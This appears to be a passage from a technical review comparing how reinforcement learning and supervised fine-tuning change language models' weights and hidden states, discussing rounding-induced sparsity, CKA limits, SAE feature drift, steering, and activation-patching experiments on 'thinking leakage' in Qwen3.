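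The starting model partly determines which weights change. In two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed, 60.5% of the weights that one run changed also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was 59.1% of the weights changed in one run and 33.2% of those changed in the other, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

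Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated training while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. With PRIME, a policy-gradient method that also rewards intermediate steps, the model trained this way scored 72.2% on a mathematics benchmark, against 69.8% for full training. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its fully trained value, but this is a loose test that much of the starting model might also have passed. The learning rate was 0.0000005, and the Adam optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001.

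In their experiments, removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping barely changed the share of weights left untouched (69.8% with them, 68.8% without). The source of the training text had a much larger effect. Supervised fine-tuning on responses sampled from the model and filtered for quality left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Imitation can therefore change as few weights as GRPO does, so this pattern does not require a scalar reward.

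### An update too small to register

Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, for example, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.000061 apart. The closest one to 0.01 is 0.010010, and the next one up is 0.010071. If a training step adds 0.000003 to a weight stored as 0.010010, the result, 0.010013, rounds back to 0.010010, and the stored weight does not change.

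Software that keeps only the bfloat16 number loses that update. Standard mixed-precision training also keeps a 32-bit master copy, in which updates accumulate. After 11 such steps in the same direction, the master copy is more than halfway to the next bfloat16 number, and the bfloat16 copy changes to 0.010071. At a learning rate of 0.00005, which *DeepSeekMath* used for supervised fine-tuning, one step would be enough. Smaller weights need fewer steps because bfloat16 numbers are closer together near zero. A weight of 0.001 would need only two steps of 0.000003.

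A count of changed weights therefore depends on the learning rate, the size of the weights and the tolerance, as well as on what the model learned. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, one model trained with the policy-gradient method PPO had 80.8% of its weights unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00001, but only 52.5% at 0.00000001.

### The three-gate account

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the fixed tolerance and counted a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value was identical before and after training. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from long runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which changed more than 60% of its weights, too many to call a small subnetwork.

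Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates", which limit an update, steer it and then hide part of it.

The KL anchor limits the size of each step. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\!\top} F\, \Delta$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to the weights. If a step can cause a divergence of at most $K$, and the response is at least $\mu$ in every direction the update uses, then the length of $\Delta$ is at most about $\sqrt{2K/\mu}$. Zhu and colleagues argue that policy gradients obey such a limit even without a KL penalty. But the limit is loose if the outputs barely respond in some direction, because $\mu$ is then tiny. It also applies to single steps, and in their own run without a penalty the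 divergence from the starting model kept growing.

A weight matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its principal directions are those it stretches most. Zhu and colleagues propose that pretraining makes a model's outputs especially sensitive to changes in these directions, so a limited update mostly changes other directions. In their measurements, reinforcement learning barely rotated the principal directions and barely changed the amounts of stretching, while supervised fine-tuning changed both more. One comparison used two models that started from the same 14-billion-parameter base and performed similarly on mathematics, which makes it less likely that the supervised model changed more simply because it learned more. The two may still have differed in learning rate or number of updates.

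Finally, low precision hides the smallest changes, as in the example above. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They still argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity rather than causing it, because separate runs from the same model tend to change the same weights.

Rounding could produce some of that agreement too, because all the runs start from the same weights, and smaller weights need a smaller change to survive rounding. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance would predict, and that reinforcement learning avoids "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its principal directions. These weights are likely to be large in the original matrix as well, so rounding would hide more of their changes. This objection applies less to the rotation measurements,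 because they don't depend on counting changed weights.

### Disrupting the geometry

Zhu and colleagues tested whether geometry steers the updates by rearranging two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing what the layers compute. They rotated the value vectors and adjusted the output matrix to undo the rotation. In one of the layers, they also changed the order of the heads. After training, they compared the positions of the changed weights with those in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two rearranged layers and stayed high in the others.

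This is good evidence that the pattern depends on the pretrained weights, but weaker evidence for the claim about sensitive directions, because the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations for the drop in overlap. Reordering heads moves their weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if training changed each head as before. Rotation mixes large and small weights, so it also changes where rounding hides updates.

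### Precision, learning rate and optimizer

Later work supports a large role for numerical precision. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured individual GRPO steps in five models with up to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of bfloat16 values did not change. This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that most weights remain untouched throughout training. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes 32-bit updates that reach nearly all weights but leave about 99% of bfloat16 values unchanged.

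Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003 in their main runs. At that rate, roughly 95% to 98% of weights are too large for a typical single update to register. Rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so developers can't eliminate the sparsity by raising the rate. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training directly in bfloat16 needs a higher rate than training with a 32-bit master copy, to make up for updates lost to rounding.

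The sparsity is still real, because the model usually computes with the bfloat16 copy. An update too small to change that copy has no effect on the model's attention or text until enough such updates accumulate.

The optimizer also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW, a common version of Adam, with plain gradient descent. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 69.5 across six benchmarks with AdamW and 70.0 with plain gradient descent. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights, while plain gradient descent changed less than 0.02%. The switch also lowered the rank of the update from 88% of the maximum to 26%. Models can therefore improve by about the same amount with very different numbers of changed weights.

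The near-full rank in the 2025 results may also be partly due to rounding errors. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out that these errors add many weak directions to an update. In the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, 52% of weights were identical before and after, and only 3% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The whole update was less than 0.5% of the size of the weights, compared with 9.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

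Rounding is not the only reason to expect concentrated updates. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, prove that the expected gradient on weight $i$ satisfies

$$|g_i| \le \sigma_R \sqrt{F_i}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the typical spread of rewards among responses to one prompt and $F_i$ measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's own responses depend on that weight. They calculated $F_i$ before training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then trained only the 0.1% of weights with the highest values. This achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% achieved 99%. A similar bound holds for supervised fine-tuning, with the spread of rewards replaced by the mismatch between the example text and the model's own. This fits the finding that imitating a model's own responses changes few weights.

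### Are the attention matrices spared?

Zhu and colleagues provide a breakdown for one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, based on five reinforcement-learning runs. They report the overlap between runs, meaning the weights changed in both runs as a share of those changed in either, and the overlap expected by chance. If two runs each change a share $p$ of the weights at random, the expected overlap is $p/(2-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives the approximate share that changed in each matrix:

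| Matrix | Share changed (derived) | Overlap between runs | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 60% | 0.580 | 0.430 |
| Key | 58% | 0.580 | 0.413 |
| Value | 64% | 0.597 | 0.467 |
| Attention output | 54% | 0.552 | 0.373 |
| Feed-forward, down | 62% | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| Feed-forward, up | 61% | 0.578 | 0.443 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 61% | 0.575 | 0.437 |

The query and key matrices changed about as much as the feed-forward ones. This result is from a single layer, but it agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that changes are spread evenly over the matrices.

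*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most reinforcement-learning updates fall in the middle layers, but it finds the same concentration after supervised fine-tuning. These differences between layers don't support the idea that attention is spared. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the query, key and value matrices form stripes along certain rows, which belong to particular heads and to particular dimensions within them. An average over a whole matrix could therefore hide large changes in a few heads.

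### Why distance is a poor guide to function

A small change in a query matrix can change which token an attention head attends to. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the query and key have 128 each, and a typical weight is 0.02. The head splits its attention evenly between two tokens. For simplicity, let every entry of the hidden state, and every entry of the difference between the two keys, be 1 or −1. Suppose every weight in the query matrix then changes by 0.0002, or 1% of its typical size.

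If the signs of these changes are random, the gap between the two attention logits typically moves by about 0.013, and the attention weight goes from 0.5 to roughly 0.503 or 0.497. If every sign favours the first token, the gap moves by

$$\frac{128 \times 4096 \times 0.0002}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 9.3$$

and the first token gets 99.99% of the attention. The two updates are exactly the same size. Real updates are unlikely to be so perfectly aligned, but training does choose its direction, so even a much smaller change could matter.

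A large change to the weights can also leave a model's output unchanged. In a standard attention head without bias terms, doubling every query weight and halving every key weight leaves all the dot products the same, so the attention pattern is identical. Zhu and colleagues also changed the weight matrices while preserving the layer's output, by rotating the value vectors.

Altaf's experiments on real models show that weight updates of the same size can have very different effects. The full post-training of Qwen3-0.6B, which covers more than reinforcement learning, raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to 64.5%. Random updates of the same size lowered it to between 4% and 6%. Altaf also trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped. The updates were equally large, but only the first model learned to prefer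 the better responses. It chose them 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the second model.

The weight evidence therefore supports the general claim that reinforcement learning, at its usual low learning rates, moves a model's weights less than typical supervised fine-tuning does. It does not support the specific claim about attention, because the query and key matrices change about as much as the other weights. If attention on fixed text still stays almost the same, the reason must be the direction of those changes, or that they matter little for the text being tested.

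## How far hidden states move

Hidden states show what a model computes more directly than its weights do. Comparing them on the same text before and after fine-tuning requires a score for how much they changed. One layer produces thousands of numbers for every token, so any single score leaves out most of the detail.

### Centered kernel alignment

A common choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether texts with similar hidden states in one model also have similar hidden states in the other. To compute it, run $n$ texts through both models, take one hidden state per text from the layer of interest, and subtract each model's average over all the texts. Put the old model's results in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the new model's in the rows of $Y$. In the usual linear version,

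$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}, \qquad K = XX^\top, \quad L = YY^\top$$

$K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the hidden states for texts $i$ and $j$ in the old model, and $L_{ij}$ is the same dot product in the new model. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables of similarities. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the tables are identical up to a constant factor.

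CKA stays at 1 if training rotates every hidden state in the same way or adds the same vector to each one. CKA subtracts the average hidden state, which removes the added vector.

CKA can also stay near 1 when a large part of the representation changes, because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. Suppose hidden states vary along 101 independent directions, one with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1 each. If training replaces the signal in one of the small directions with something unrelated, CKA only falls to 1 − 1/10,100 = 0.9999. If it replaces all 100 of them, which carry half of the total variance, CKA is still 10,000/10,100 = 0.99. A direction that determines whether the model refuses a request could easily be one of the small ones.

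The standard estimate is also biased upward, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. With 200 texts, two unrelated sets of 4,096 independent random features would score about 0.95. The bias is smaller for real hidden states, which have far fewer independent directions, but a high score is still weak evidence of similarity without a comparison that scores low.

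### Reinforcement learning and imitation at similar accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on new tasks, using GRPO for some versions and supervised fine-tuning for others. They compared versions with similar accuracy on the new task by running them on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity of the hidden states to those of the original model was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

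The score is a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbours in both models. This makes it more sensitive to local rearrangements than ordinary CKA, so the 0.94 here can't be compared with an ordinary CKA of 0.94.

Some of the usual confounds are weaker in this experiment because GRPO had no KL penalty and the learning rates overlapped (0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO, 0.00001 to 0.00009 for supervised fine-tuning). But GRPO used the model's own samples as training text, while the examples for supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and science came from two other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

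Shenfeld and colleagues mainly wanted to explain forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during training on a new task. They found that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in language models. In the small network, how far hidden activations moved accounted for only 52% to 55%, so measuring hidden-state drift is a poor substitute for measuring forgetting.

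Their explanation is that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a correct short answer with probability 0.3, a correct long answer with probability 0.2 and wrong answers the rest of the time. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.4. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log 2 = 0.69, the lowest possible for a distribution that is always correct. Supervised training on only the long answers pulls the model towards a distribution that is no more accurate but has a divergence of log 5 = 1.61.

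Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, a policy gradient converges to the always-correct model that diverges least from the starting model. The proof assumes a family of models with a simple geometry that neural networks generally lack. It also concerns output probabilities, and a model's hidden states could change while its outputs stay similar.

### The same text at three stages of training

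Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, measured ordinary CKA across a longer training pipeline. They trained published base models on about 27 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics, code and science (mid-training), and then applied reinforcement learning. For three of the models, they ran the same 600 texts, 200 of each of three kinds, through the model from every stage and averaged the hidden states over each text's tokens.

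The table gives the lowest CKA of any layer between the mid-trained model and the model after reinforcement learning. The last column shows how often each model solved problems from a mathematics benchmark.

| Model | Wikipedia | Web text | Mathematics prompts | Problems solved, before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 75.5% → 79.5% |
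| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 43.1% → 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 61.6% → 83.0% |

Mid-training had a much larger effect. On mathematics prompts, CKA between the base and mid-trained models fell to about 0.63 in Granite's last layer and 0.41 in one of Nemotron-H's later layers. These low scores show that bias doesn't explain the high scores in the table.

Comparing mid-training with reinforcement learning is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does, because the two stages differ so much in scale. Mid-training moved the weights 580 times as far as reinforcement learning did in Granite and 370 times as far in Nemotron-H.

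The gap between the two stages in how far hidden states moved is also smaller than the CKA figures suggest. CKA has its maximum at 1, so for small changes the shortfall from 1 grows with the square of the change, as KL divergence does. In Granite, the shortfall on mathematics prompts was 0.37 after mid-training and 0.0003 after reinforcement learning. Taking square roots suggests that mid-training moved the hidden states about 35 times as far, though this is very rough because the square rule breaks down for a change as large as mid-training's. Still, the estimate suggests that reinforcement learning moved hidden states much further than mid-training did per unit of distance in weight space.

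LLaMA solved 50% more problems after reinforcement learning, yet the CKA similarity between its hidden states before and after training never fell below 0.9996. The setup could hide the relevant changes. Because the hidden states are averaged over tokens, a shift at one token out of 100 moves the average by a hundredth as much. Also, none of the texts were worked solutions by the trained model, where we would most expect its computation to differ.

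### Directions for particular concepts

Some researchers look for changes in specific directions rather than in overall geometry. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied seven concepts related to safety and alignment, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each concept, they collected pairs of examples, such as a sycophantic continuation and a non-sycophantic one, and recorded the hidden state at each example's last token. The distance between the two groups' averages measures how strongly the model separates them. They divided the distance after training by the distance before, so a ratio below 1 means training compressed the concept.

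Four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on mathematics and programming. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the separation of several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, and left others, such as stereotypes, nearly unchanged. GRPO changed separation little, with ratios close to 1. Scores on alignment benchmarks also moved less after GRPO, by an average of 1.5 percentage points compared with 5.0 after supervised fine-tuning. Across checkpoints, the change in a concept's separation correlated with the change in the matching behaviour, with absolute values between 0.57 and 0.95. Some of these correlations were negative, so more separation doesn't always mean better behaviour.

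Besides using a different method, the GRPO runs had a small KL penalty, a lower learning rate and fewer than half as many updates as the supervised fine-tuning runs. If the supervised learning-rate schedules decayed to zero, the sum of their learning rates over all updates was nearly five times GRPO's on mathematics and about twice GRPO's on programming. With an Adam-type optimizer, that sum roughly limits how far each weight can move. Each combination of model, method and task was run only once.

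The ratio measures only the distance between the two averages. If training rotated a concept's direction without changing that distance, the ratio would stay at 1.

Nabi (2026) reports in *Beyond Fixed Directions* that GRPO rotated the direction that separates reasoning questions from factual ones in Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states. The directions before and after GRPO had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, although a new probe still separated the two kinds of question perfectly. In the last layer, a question's hidden states before and after GRPO had an average cosine similarity of 0.49.

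Nabi found far more drift than other studies did, and GRPO may not have caused all of it. Nabi compared a public GRPO checkpoint with a version of Qwen3-0.6B. If the checkpoint's developers started from a different version, the measured drift also includes the difference between the two versions.

### Which attention heads a task relies on

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared circuits (the sets of components that together produce a behaviour) in a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version after reinforcement learning. For each model, they took pairs of chemistry questions with different answers and learned which attention heads to swap from one question's run into the other's to change the answer, using as few heads as possible.

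The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 attention heads. Of those 297 heads, 52% were also in the model's circuit after supervised fine-tuning, and 68% were after reinforcement learning.

This result is hard to use as a comparison of the two training methods, because the reinforcement-learning model was trained starting from the supervised one. Even so, it overlapped more with the base model than the supervised model did. Reinforcement learning may have restored part of the original circuit, or the procedure for finding circuits may be noisy.

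The numbers somewhat support the second reading. The supervised model's circuit contained 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the base circuit, not much below the observed 52%. For the reinforcement-learning model, the expected overlap by chance is 51%, and the observed overlap was 68%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report running the procedure twice on the same model, which would show how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed.

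The circuits also concern the kind of question the models were learning to answer, so they give no direct evidence that reinforcement learning protects the circuits behind older abilities. The reinforcement-learning model did retain those abilities better than the supervised model, even though its KL divergence from the base model was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues see this as a problem for explanations based on KL divergence. But they measured the divergence on the older tasks, whereas *RL's Razor* relates forgetting to divergence on the new task.

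### One feature dictionary for 13 checkpoints

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what changes in hidden states during a run. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in hidden-state space, and researchers interpret it by looking at the text where it is active.

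If researchers train a separate SAE for each checkpoint, feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in another. Du and colleagues' method, Fixed-SAE Track, avoids this by training one SAE on hidden states pooled from all the checkpoints and then freezing it. They applied it to 13 checkpoints from 600 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The SAE represents each hidden state of 1,536 numbers using exactly 32 of its 12,288 features. They read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, so every checkpoint had the same text.

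The drift of a feature is its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average at the first. With dictionaries for several depths, the largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, the layer studied most closely. Some growth with depth is natural, because changes in earlier layers carry through to later ones.

The absolute size of the drift is hard to judge. The paper gives a maximum of 0.060, but for some of the same features it also lists drifts between 0.11 and 0.81 in individual runs, so the two sets of figures can't be on the same scale.

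About ten features accounted for most of the change. The features that grew were active mainly on arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the starts of new reasoning steps. Those that shrank were active on objects and units from the problem and on connecting phrases. About 86% of the total growth happened in the first 50 steps.

The dictionary fails to reconstruct 52% to 54% of the variance in the hidden states, so features outside it could change without appearing in the results. The set of active features also changed more than the short list suggests. The overlap between the first and last checkpoints (shared features divided by all features active in either) was 0.716. If this is an average over individual prompts, about 5 of the 32 active features were different at the last checkpoint.

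### Adding the features to the original model

Du and colleagues then tested whether the features that grew could reproduce the effect of training. They added the features' directions $d_f$ to the original model's hidden states at layer 27, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} d_f$$

The reward during training required a correct answer inside a particular wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. The results therefore include strict accuracy (a correct answer in a valid wrapper), accuracy regardless of format, and the share of responses with a valid wrapper.

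| Model | Strict accuracy | Accuracy ignoring format | Valid wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Original, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Original, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Original, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After GRPO | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

With steering at a strength of 10, the original model did as well as the trained one. Steering in random directions did not produce the same peak. The figures are consistent with a test of 120 problems, so strict accuracy rose from 6 correct answers to 23 with steering, compared with 21 after GRPO. Ignoring format, the original model solved 33 problems, the steered model 40 and the trained model 37, and differences this small could be chance. The steered model's score is also slightly inflated because it comes from the best of four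 strengths. In this short run, then, reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to present answers in a form the grader accepts.

This intervention also shows that CKA can miss a change that affects accuracy. It adds the same vector to every hidden state at layer 27, so on fixed text the CKA between the original and steered models at that layer is exactly 1, even though steering nearly quadrupled strict accuracy.

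Longer training raised accuracy as well as changing the format. The first run had levelled off because its learning rate decayed towards zero. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy ignoring format rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and 98% of responses had a valid wrapper. If this test also had 120 problems, the gain is 13 problems, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

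Steering was much less successful at reproducing arithmetic ability. Du and colleagues identified a separate set of features active during difficult calculations. Removing them from a trained model lowered its format-free accuracy on school mathematics from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by 0.008. But setting the arithmetic features to a high value in the original model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from training.

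The trained model seems to keep these features active throughout a solution, whereas they fade in the original model. A measurement at the last token of the prompt can't detect such a difference. But the two models presumably wrote different solutions, so differences in the text could explain some of the fading.

Even where training improved the answers themselves, the original model could often produce the correct ones. In a mathematics version of the same model family, 29 problems went from wrong to right after reinforcement learning. The original model had solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%. A modest shift in probabilities can fix such problems, so small drift in the hidden states is less surprising.

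Du and colleagues found similar types of growing features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also tried other policy-gradient methods, and the drifts from every pair of methods were positively correlated. But they did not apply their analysis to a supervised fine-tuning run, so their results can't show that small, concentrated drift is specific to reinforcement learning.

### The scalar reward or the model's own samples?

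The small drift in hidden states could come from the scalar reward or from training on text the model itself generates. GRPO and supervised fine-tuning differ in both respects, so a plain comparison of the two can't separate these explanations.

The gradient is one reason to think the source of the training text matters. Let $p$ be the model's next-token distribution at some position and $q$ the distribution of the next token in the training text. Averaged over that text, supervised fine-tuning pushes the logits by $q - p$. Suppose the model writes "so" 70% of the time and "therefore" 20%, and the training text has these shares reversed. The average push is then −0.5 on "so" and +0.5 on "therefore", even if the choice doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Text from outside the model contains many such differences, and their gradients all update the layers below.

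If the text comes from the model, $q = p$ and this push averages to zero. Multiplying by the advantage $A$ leaves an average push on token $v$ of

$$p_v\,\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid v] - \mathbb{E}[A]\big)$$

which is zero unless choosing that token goes with a higher or lower reward. The same holds for a plain reward of 0 or 1, with no negative values. Positive and negative advantages could also cancel irrelevant differences in outside text, though, so the formula alone doesn't settle which explanation matters more.

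Shenfeld and colleagues tried to separate the two on science questions with four training methods:

| | Model's own samples | Text from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce: stays close | Supervised fine-tuning: moves far |
| Also learns from wrong answers | GRPO: stays close | SimPO: moves far |

"Close" and "far" refer to KL divergence from the original model at the same accuracy on the new task. The method called 1–0 Reinforce amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, sampled anew during training. It stayed close to the original model, as GRPO did, so negative examples are not necessary for staying close. SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, moved far from the original model, as supervised fine-tuning did.

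The SimPO result is less informative about scalar rewards. Its wrong answers came from an outside model and its correct ones from the supervised dataset, so irrelevant differences in style could correlate with correctness and fail to cancel. A better test of a scalar reward on outside text would be to score several responses from one outside model and compute advantages among them.

Supervised training on carefully chosen data can also limit forgetting, even though the model receives no reward during that training. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses from a version trained with reinforcement learning, it kept as much of its earlier ability as that version did, at the same accuracy on the new task. In their small network, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

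*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO usually made little difference to forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning on correct samples from the starting model still caused more forgetting than GRPO. Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch prevented much of this forgetting, probably because repeated training on a fixed set makes the model memorize particular responses, whereas new samples reflect its current behavior. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

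These experiments measured forgetting and output probabilities, so they provide only indirect evidence about hidden states. Constrained versions of supervised fine-tuning provide more direct evidence. When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, the compressed concepts moved back towards their original separation. In one model, the ratio for refusal rose from 0.87 with a weak penalty to 0.92 with stronger ones. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another constrained method. In most comparisons, it kept average hidden states closer to those of the original model than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. Training can therefore limit drift without a scalar reward.

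The evidence suggests that drift is small mainly because the model trains on its own samples, which fits the earlier finding that imitating such samples leaves most weights unchanged. But *RL's Razor* reports hidden-state similarity only for GRPO and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Measuring it for the model trained with 1–0 Reinforce and the one that imitated a reinforcement-learning model would test this explanation directly. If both scored near 0.94, the source of the training text would account for most of the gap. If both scored near 0.56, staying close in output probabilities would not be enough to keep hidden states close, and something else about GRPO would be responsible.

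## Interventions that test whether small internal changes carry the behaviour

Similarity scores don't show whether a change in hidden states affects behaviour. Researchers can test this by undoing the change in the trained model or copying it into the original one. The steering experiment with SAE features was a crude form of copying, because it added the same vector at every token. Activation patching is more precise because it replaces part of one run's activations with another run's, token by token, and can therefore transfer the actual changes from training.

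### Drift towards a mode the model already had

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* applies this method to Qwen3 models, which use the same weights in two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long chain of reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then answers. In non-thinking mode, the software ends the prompt with an empty thinking block (the two markers with nothing between them), and the model usually writes much shorter working before it answers.

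The researchers trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO in non-thinking mode. The reward was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, so it did not directly favour long or reflective responses. They tested the models on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard secondary-school competition. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43% in 67 training steps. Its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" went from 1.3 to 13.0 per response.

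These are all features of thinking mode, in which the original model solved 74% of the problems. The paper's hypothesis, "thinking leakage", is that most of the gain comes from making this existing behaviour available in non-thinking mode.

To look for the same drift inside the model, the researchers used a fixed-text comparison. They ran the original model on its own non-thinking responses twice, once after each kind of prompt. The difference between the average hidden states at the middle layer is the thinking direction, $v$. They then ran the trained model on the same responses after the non-thinking prompt, and called the change from the original model $\delta$. The shift towards thinking mode is

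$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \delta, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means training moved the hidden states as far along this direction as switching modes would. The shift was 0.56 in the 8B model, 0.40 in the 4B model and 0.21 in the smallest.

The 8B model's hidden states also moved at right angles to the thinking direction, by 0.58 of the distance between the modes. By Pythagoras, the total change is 0.81 of that distance, and the trained model ends up 0.73 of it away from thinking mode. The model therefore moved 56% of the way along the line between the modes but ended up only 27% closer to thinking mode. Training did something besides moving the model towards thinking mode, but $\alpha$ does not identify what.

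A shift of this size could still look negligible on a general similarity score. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) studied the same effect separately and found that Qwen3-8B's average hidden states in the two modes were only 11.3 degrees apart at layer 20, a cosine similarity of 0.98. The states were this similar even though the comparison used each mode's own text and the model's accuracy differs greatly between the modes.

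### Exchanging eight dimensions out of 4,096

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* next tests whether the 8B model's gain depends on this drift. At each layer, it builds a "thinking subspace" of eight dimensions. One is the average difference between the hidden states after the two kinds of prompt, and the other seven capture as much as possible of the remaining variation in that difference from token to token. It uses only the original model and training prompts to choose these dimensions, so GRPO's changes cannot influence the choice.

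One model then generated a response while the other processed the same tokens. After each of the first 35 of the 36 layers, the software updated the hidden state of the model doing the writing:

$$h_{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_{\text{target}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

The columns of $Q$ are the eight dimensions, and multiplying a vector by $QQ^{\top}$ keeps only the part that lies within them. The other 4,088 dimensions are unchanged. As controls, the researchers exchanged eight dimensions in which ordinary hidden states vary the most, and eight random ones.

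| Model that writes | Dimensions taken from the other model | Accuracy | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.189 | |
| Trained | none | 0.411 | |
| Trained | thinking subspace | 0.244 | 75% removed |
| Trained | high-variance subspace | 0.361 | 22% removed |
| Trained | random subspace | 0.417 | none removed |
| Original | thinking subspace | 0.300 | 50% transferred |
| Original | high-variance subspace | 0.244 | 25% transferred |
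| Original | random subspace | 0.211 | 10% transferred |

Swapping the values changed response length as well as accuracy. Restoring the original values in the trained model cut its average response from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens, and putting the trained values into the original model lengthened its average response from 2,700 to 4,500. Both models processed identical tokens at every step, so the differences in the swapped values came from the weights. A change confined to 0.2% of the dimensions therefore accounts for a large part of the new behaviour.

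Removing the change (the 75% figure) tests whether the trained model depends on it, while transferring it (the 50% figure) tests whether it is enough without the rest of what GRPO did. Any part of the gain that requires both this change and another one counts towards the 75% but not the 50%, so the two figures are not shares of one total.

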